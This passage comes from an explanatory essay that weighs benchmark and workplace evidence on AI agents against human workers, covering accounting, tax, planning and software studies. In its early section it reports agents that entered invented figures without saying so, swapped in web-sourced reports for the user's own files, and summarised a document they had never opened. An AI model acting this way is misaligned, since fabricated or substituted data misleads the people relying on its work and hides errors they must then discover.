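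This made the agents fast, as the earlier time and cost figures show, but they did poorly on tasks that required visual perception. Programs checked the work at several points in each task, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

How the agents failed is more worrying than how often. One agent, asked to enter the amounts from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, couldn't read the photographs, so it entered made-up but plausible amounts without flagging the problem. Another couldn't extract figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. This may do no harm with public companies, but with a client's private accounts, the substitute could belong to the wrong company or the wrong year.

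An invented amount is worse for an employer than a blank cell because somebody has to discover that it is wrong. These agents are old, but newer ones can still invent information. As described earlier, GPT-5.5 did much the same when it summarized a project document it had never opened.

The freelancers sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made a page for laptops only. A checking program measures this only if its author wrote a test for it, so the measured gap may understate the difference a client would see.

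The study also reports that freelancers who used AI for part of a task worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and repair the result. The second figure deserves little weight because it rests on about three cases. Freelancers used AI in about a quarter of the 48 human workflows, and handed over the whole task in only a quarter of those. Less skilled freelancers may also have been more likely to delegate everything.

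In one further trial, a person found the files that Manus had failed to locate, and Manus then finished the analysis correctly. Together they took 68.7% less time than a person alone. This single example suggests a sensible division of labour, with a person removing the obstacle and the agent doing the part that code can handle.

The study used three people per task and agents from 2025 or earlier, so its success rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. Its lasting contribution is its account of how agents write programs instead of working visually, and how this can lead them to deliver invented data.

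### Why the verdicts differ

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. One of the agents that lost to the freelancers ran on GPT-4o, which scored close to zero on the accounting scenarios that Opus 5 later completed perfectly. If Barton had run the same study with the best models of mid-2024, the accountants would have won easily.

But the models' ages can't explain all the differences in results, because Opus 5 was tested in two of the studies. It scored 100% in accounting but produced a usable plan in only 77% of attempts in operations research. Fable 5.2, a newer model, fell short on all of Epoch AI's tasks.

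The structure of the work is a better explanation. The accounting scenarios specified the table the agent had to deliver, and the figures it needed were somewhere in the files. Finding them was hard in a way that suits an agent, which can read every file however tedious that is. In operations research, the agent also had to work out what the problem was, and most of the recorded errors arose at that step. Planning a research project is even less structured, since part of the job is deciding which question is worth asking.

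The studies also differed in how heavily they penalized a single mistake. The security study gave something close to partial credit, because a missed weakness simply earned no points. Wang and colleagues rejected any plan that broke a hard rule, and Epoch AI judged that work meeting 65% of its criteria was still unacceptable. In accounting, the requirements depended on one another, so one mistake could ruin several results. This strictness hurt the people rather than the agents, because the people overlooked things.

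Being able to check results matters during a task as well as afterwards. An agent reconciling accounts can see that two totals disagree and look for the reason. An agent planning deliveries can test its plan against the rules it knows about, but the test will miss any rule it has misunderstood. Nothing in a program reveals that a chart is too crowded or that an experiment's main finding is really caused by a fault in its set-up. The agent has to use judgment to notice such problems, and Hong's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that they often fail to.

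The studies also differed in how they treated context. Barton's scenarios removed it for both sides, which probably hurt the accountants more, since much of an experienced accountant's value comes from knowing a particular company and whom to ask. In the operations research study, context was available on request, but the agents asked nearly all their questions before they knew what they needed. Epoch AI's standard relies heavily on context, because its employees have learned from months of feedback what their colleagues consider a clear chart or a worthwhile finding.

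## From task scores to real jobs

Test tasks leave out most of what employees learn from months of working together. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index get one fixed prompt and hand in one set of files. At work, people usually settle what is wanted over several exchanges, and they have to keep the company's policies and strategy in mind.

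In a real office, an accountant might have to start the September reconciliation without being asked, after noticing that the cash balance looks odd. They might remember that one customer always pays late. Halfway through, the finance manager might say that the bank now needs the figures for a loan application, which changes what the workbook has to show. A colleague in sales might have to confirm a credit note before the workbook can be finished. The accountant then signs the result and is responsible for any errors. An agent can't take on that responsibility, so it falls to whoever approves the agent's workbook, and that person needs enough time and skill to find the errors.

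### What the client didn't ask

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark released in October, tests some of this in tax work. Tax experts wrote and reviewed its 50 assignments, which include 1,789 files in total. In one, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An American homeowner can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax after living in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. OpenAI's Astra correctly answered that both dates qualify.

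Anna would stop qualifying for the exclusion around the end of August 2027, so she could lose it if the sale slipped by more than seven months. Anthropic's Opus found this deadline in all five attempts, while Astra found it in none of its five. A tax adviser would be expected to mention the deadline, even though the client had asked only about two dates.

Opus 5.5 wasn't reliably careful, though. In another assignment, it told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that unverified assumption.

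The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6%. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so some failed attempts may be usable after a small correction. The pass rate also doesn't measure how often a tax adviser would pass with the same files. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test exposes a weakness that more expert data might fix. Anna's case is still useful because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

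### Asking for what matters

Anna's deadline could be worked out from what she had told the agent, but often only somebody else knows the missing fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for such facts. Its benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as arranging door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows facts about the day that the records lack, for example that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40.

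To find out which facts are worth asking about, Tang and colleagues use an optimisation program. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is then its regret:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

A fact's regret is how much the safest plan could still lose if the agent never learned that fact. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit, but the same blend is best at either price, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. Tang and colleagues also pair useful facts with similar-sounding ones that leave the plan unchanged, and an agent that asks about everything finds both.

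When four leading models received all the facts in the first message, their first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for facts, the figure rose to between 58% and 98%. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the relevant facts. The agents in the operations research study had similar trouble asking useful questions.

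The test is harsher than a real office in one respect, because the operator must refuse general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher would probably answer. The people in the study played the operators, so the study can't show whether a human planner would have asked better questions.

In 79 sessions with 19 human operators, 43% of the operators' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator played by a language model. A benchmark with such a helpful simulated client may therefore overrate an agent's ability to recover from a bad first plan. With human operators, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions, and its final plan, after up to two revisions, in 8%. The first plan's failure rate still matters because drivers in a real depot might leave before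 the agent revises the plan.

### The developers who felt faster

Tests of agents working alone also leave out the most common arrangement, in which a person uses the agent. METR studied this arrangement in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from large software projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

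The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because the tasks were assigned at random, the slowdown can't be explained by developers saving AI for their hardest work. But the sample was small, and developers who know a project this well have the least to gain from an assistant unfamiliar with it. The tools are also long out of date. The error in the developers' own estimates is likely to be a more lasting finding, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

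In February 2026, METR reported that newer models probably sped developers up materially, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably with this kind of trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others joined but held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

A trial can miss the benefit of AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but does nothing for the rest. If the developer leaves those five out of the trial, the trial will show no effect, even though AI would cut the total time from 20 hours to 15.

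METR found a further problem: many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three tasks together, each of which would take two hours without AI, and finishes them all after three hours. Timed separately, each task took an hour longer with AI, but the developer did six hours' work in three.

### Three comparisons for three decisions

METR's trial compared people who could use AI with people who couldn't, while Barton compared agents with accountants who worked without agents. An agent could therefore beat people on its own even if using AI slowed people down in METR's trial. Neither result shows what a person adds to an agent.

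| Comparison | Decision it informs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone against person alone | Whether to hand over a whole task without supervision | Barton's accounting scenarios |
| Person with agent against person alone | Whether to give staff the agent | METR's developer trial |
| Person with agent against agent alone | Whether to keep a person on the task | Workspace-Bench's office tasks |

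Suppose an accountant working alone gets 85% of reconciliations right, an agent alone gets 80%, and an accountant who checks the agent's work gets 95%. The firm should buy the agent and keep the accountant to check its work. If a better agent later reached 95% alone and the accountant's checking added nothing, the firm would have just as much reason to buy that agent but no reason to have the accountant check its work.

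Any two of these differences determine the third if all are calculated on the same tasks with the same measure. In the example, the accountant scores 10 points higher with the agent than without it, and the agent alone scores 5 points lower than the accountant alone, so the two together score 15 points higher than the agent alone. This calculation is rarely possible with published studies because they use different tasks, people and measures, so subtracting Barton's result from METR's, for example, would be meaningless.

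### What OpenAI and Google found at work

AI companies can observe agents on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

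OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November and used an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without intervention completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

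The kind of work mattered as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The average success rate for "research tasks" therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers hand over.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, found that the company's AI research and development had not sped up significantly from end to end. Some components were becoming automated, but Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

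### Are the benchmark horizons wrong?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the benchmark trends. Naam puts the best models' time horizon for 1 September at 26.7 hours for 80% success. The horizons Naam derives from internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

The low internal figures are plausible. Fitting METR's curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, and placing each band at its geometric midpoint, gives similar results:

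| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The benchmark side of the ratio is weaker. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed the figure from an index of general benchmark scores. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November were for 50% success. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, that is about 5.4 hours at 80% success, which is 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI instead of 133 times. When Naam uses estimates matched to the companies' models, the ratios are 33 and 41. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

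Even a twelvefold gap would matter to a firm, but it isn't clear that METR and OpenAI are counting the same kind of hours. METR mostly counts the hours of skilled newcomers, while OpenAI may be counting those of its own researchers. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, 2.2 insider hours would equal 11 to 40 contractor hours, a range that includes METR's 27. The conversion is rough, so it shows only that the gap could be an artefact.

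The definition of success differs too. A benchmark agent has a complete brief and fails if its result is wrong. OpenAI's 46% and 35% exclude any success that needed a researcher's intervention, even a single remark about a missing file. If half the successes on the longer tasks still involved some help in October, agents and researchers together completed about 70% of those tasks.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam replies to in an addendum. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher can't know in advance that an idea won't work. If 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. This would lower an 80% horizon drastically but a 50% horizon much less.

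Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In the table, the 80% horizon barely changes from March to October, but the 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% values also lie well outside the two bands used to calculate them. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, this worse result would have raised the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 36.

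Naam is right that a firm shouldn't hand agents three days of ordinary work just because they have a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark. Even with expert users and generous budgets, OpenAI's agents fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The ratio of 133 has much weaker support, and OpenAI's figures don't show that the benchmark trend gives the wrong pace of improvement.

### Fitting the agent into the job, or the job around the agent

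High benchmark scores can overstate what an agent is worth to an employer, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a month-end close takes an accountant 40 hours, with 16 spent on reconciliations and entries and 24 on chasing documents, asking questions and explaining the results. An agent takes over the reconciliations and entries, and checking its work takes 4 hours. The firm saves 12 hours, or 30%, even if the agent beats every accountant on a test of reconciliations. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score high on the benchmarks they reviewed to change work in this way, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

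The opposite argument is that much of the work in the other 24 hours exists because the firm organised its bookkeeping around people, who can't match every receipt on the day it arrives. If staff photographed receipts immediately and an agent matched them each evening, somebody could ask about the missing $210 the next morning, while the customer still remembered the payment. The accountant might then have much less to chase at month end. A test that gives an agent the task in its old form would not measure this gain.

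There are signs of such reorganisation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's Codex. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used "skills", stored instructions that let people share a complex workflow. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and OpenAI says one team stopped holding them.

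These figures mostly measure activity. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, but producing more text doesn't make a legal department proportionally more useful. Most of Johnston's co-authors work for OpenAI, and the two lead academics were its paid contractors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complain of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgment. Yet in a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Such answers may be unreliable, since the developers METR studied were badly wrong about a simpler question.

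Evidence on final output is mixed. Google found no significant acceleration overall. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. As The Rundown AI notes, the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

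A bookkeeping company could run a better test by randomising clients instead of tasks. With 200 similar clients, it could reorganise the work around agents for 100 randomly chosen clients and keep the usual process for the rest. After six months, it would compare total staff hours, the cost of the agents and the errors that surfaced later. Staff couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and running several agents at once would no longer distort the result, because the company would count hours per client. It would need separate teams for the two groups, since an accountant who learned a better way of closing the books would be tempted to use it for all clients.
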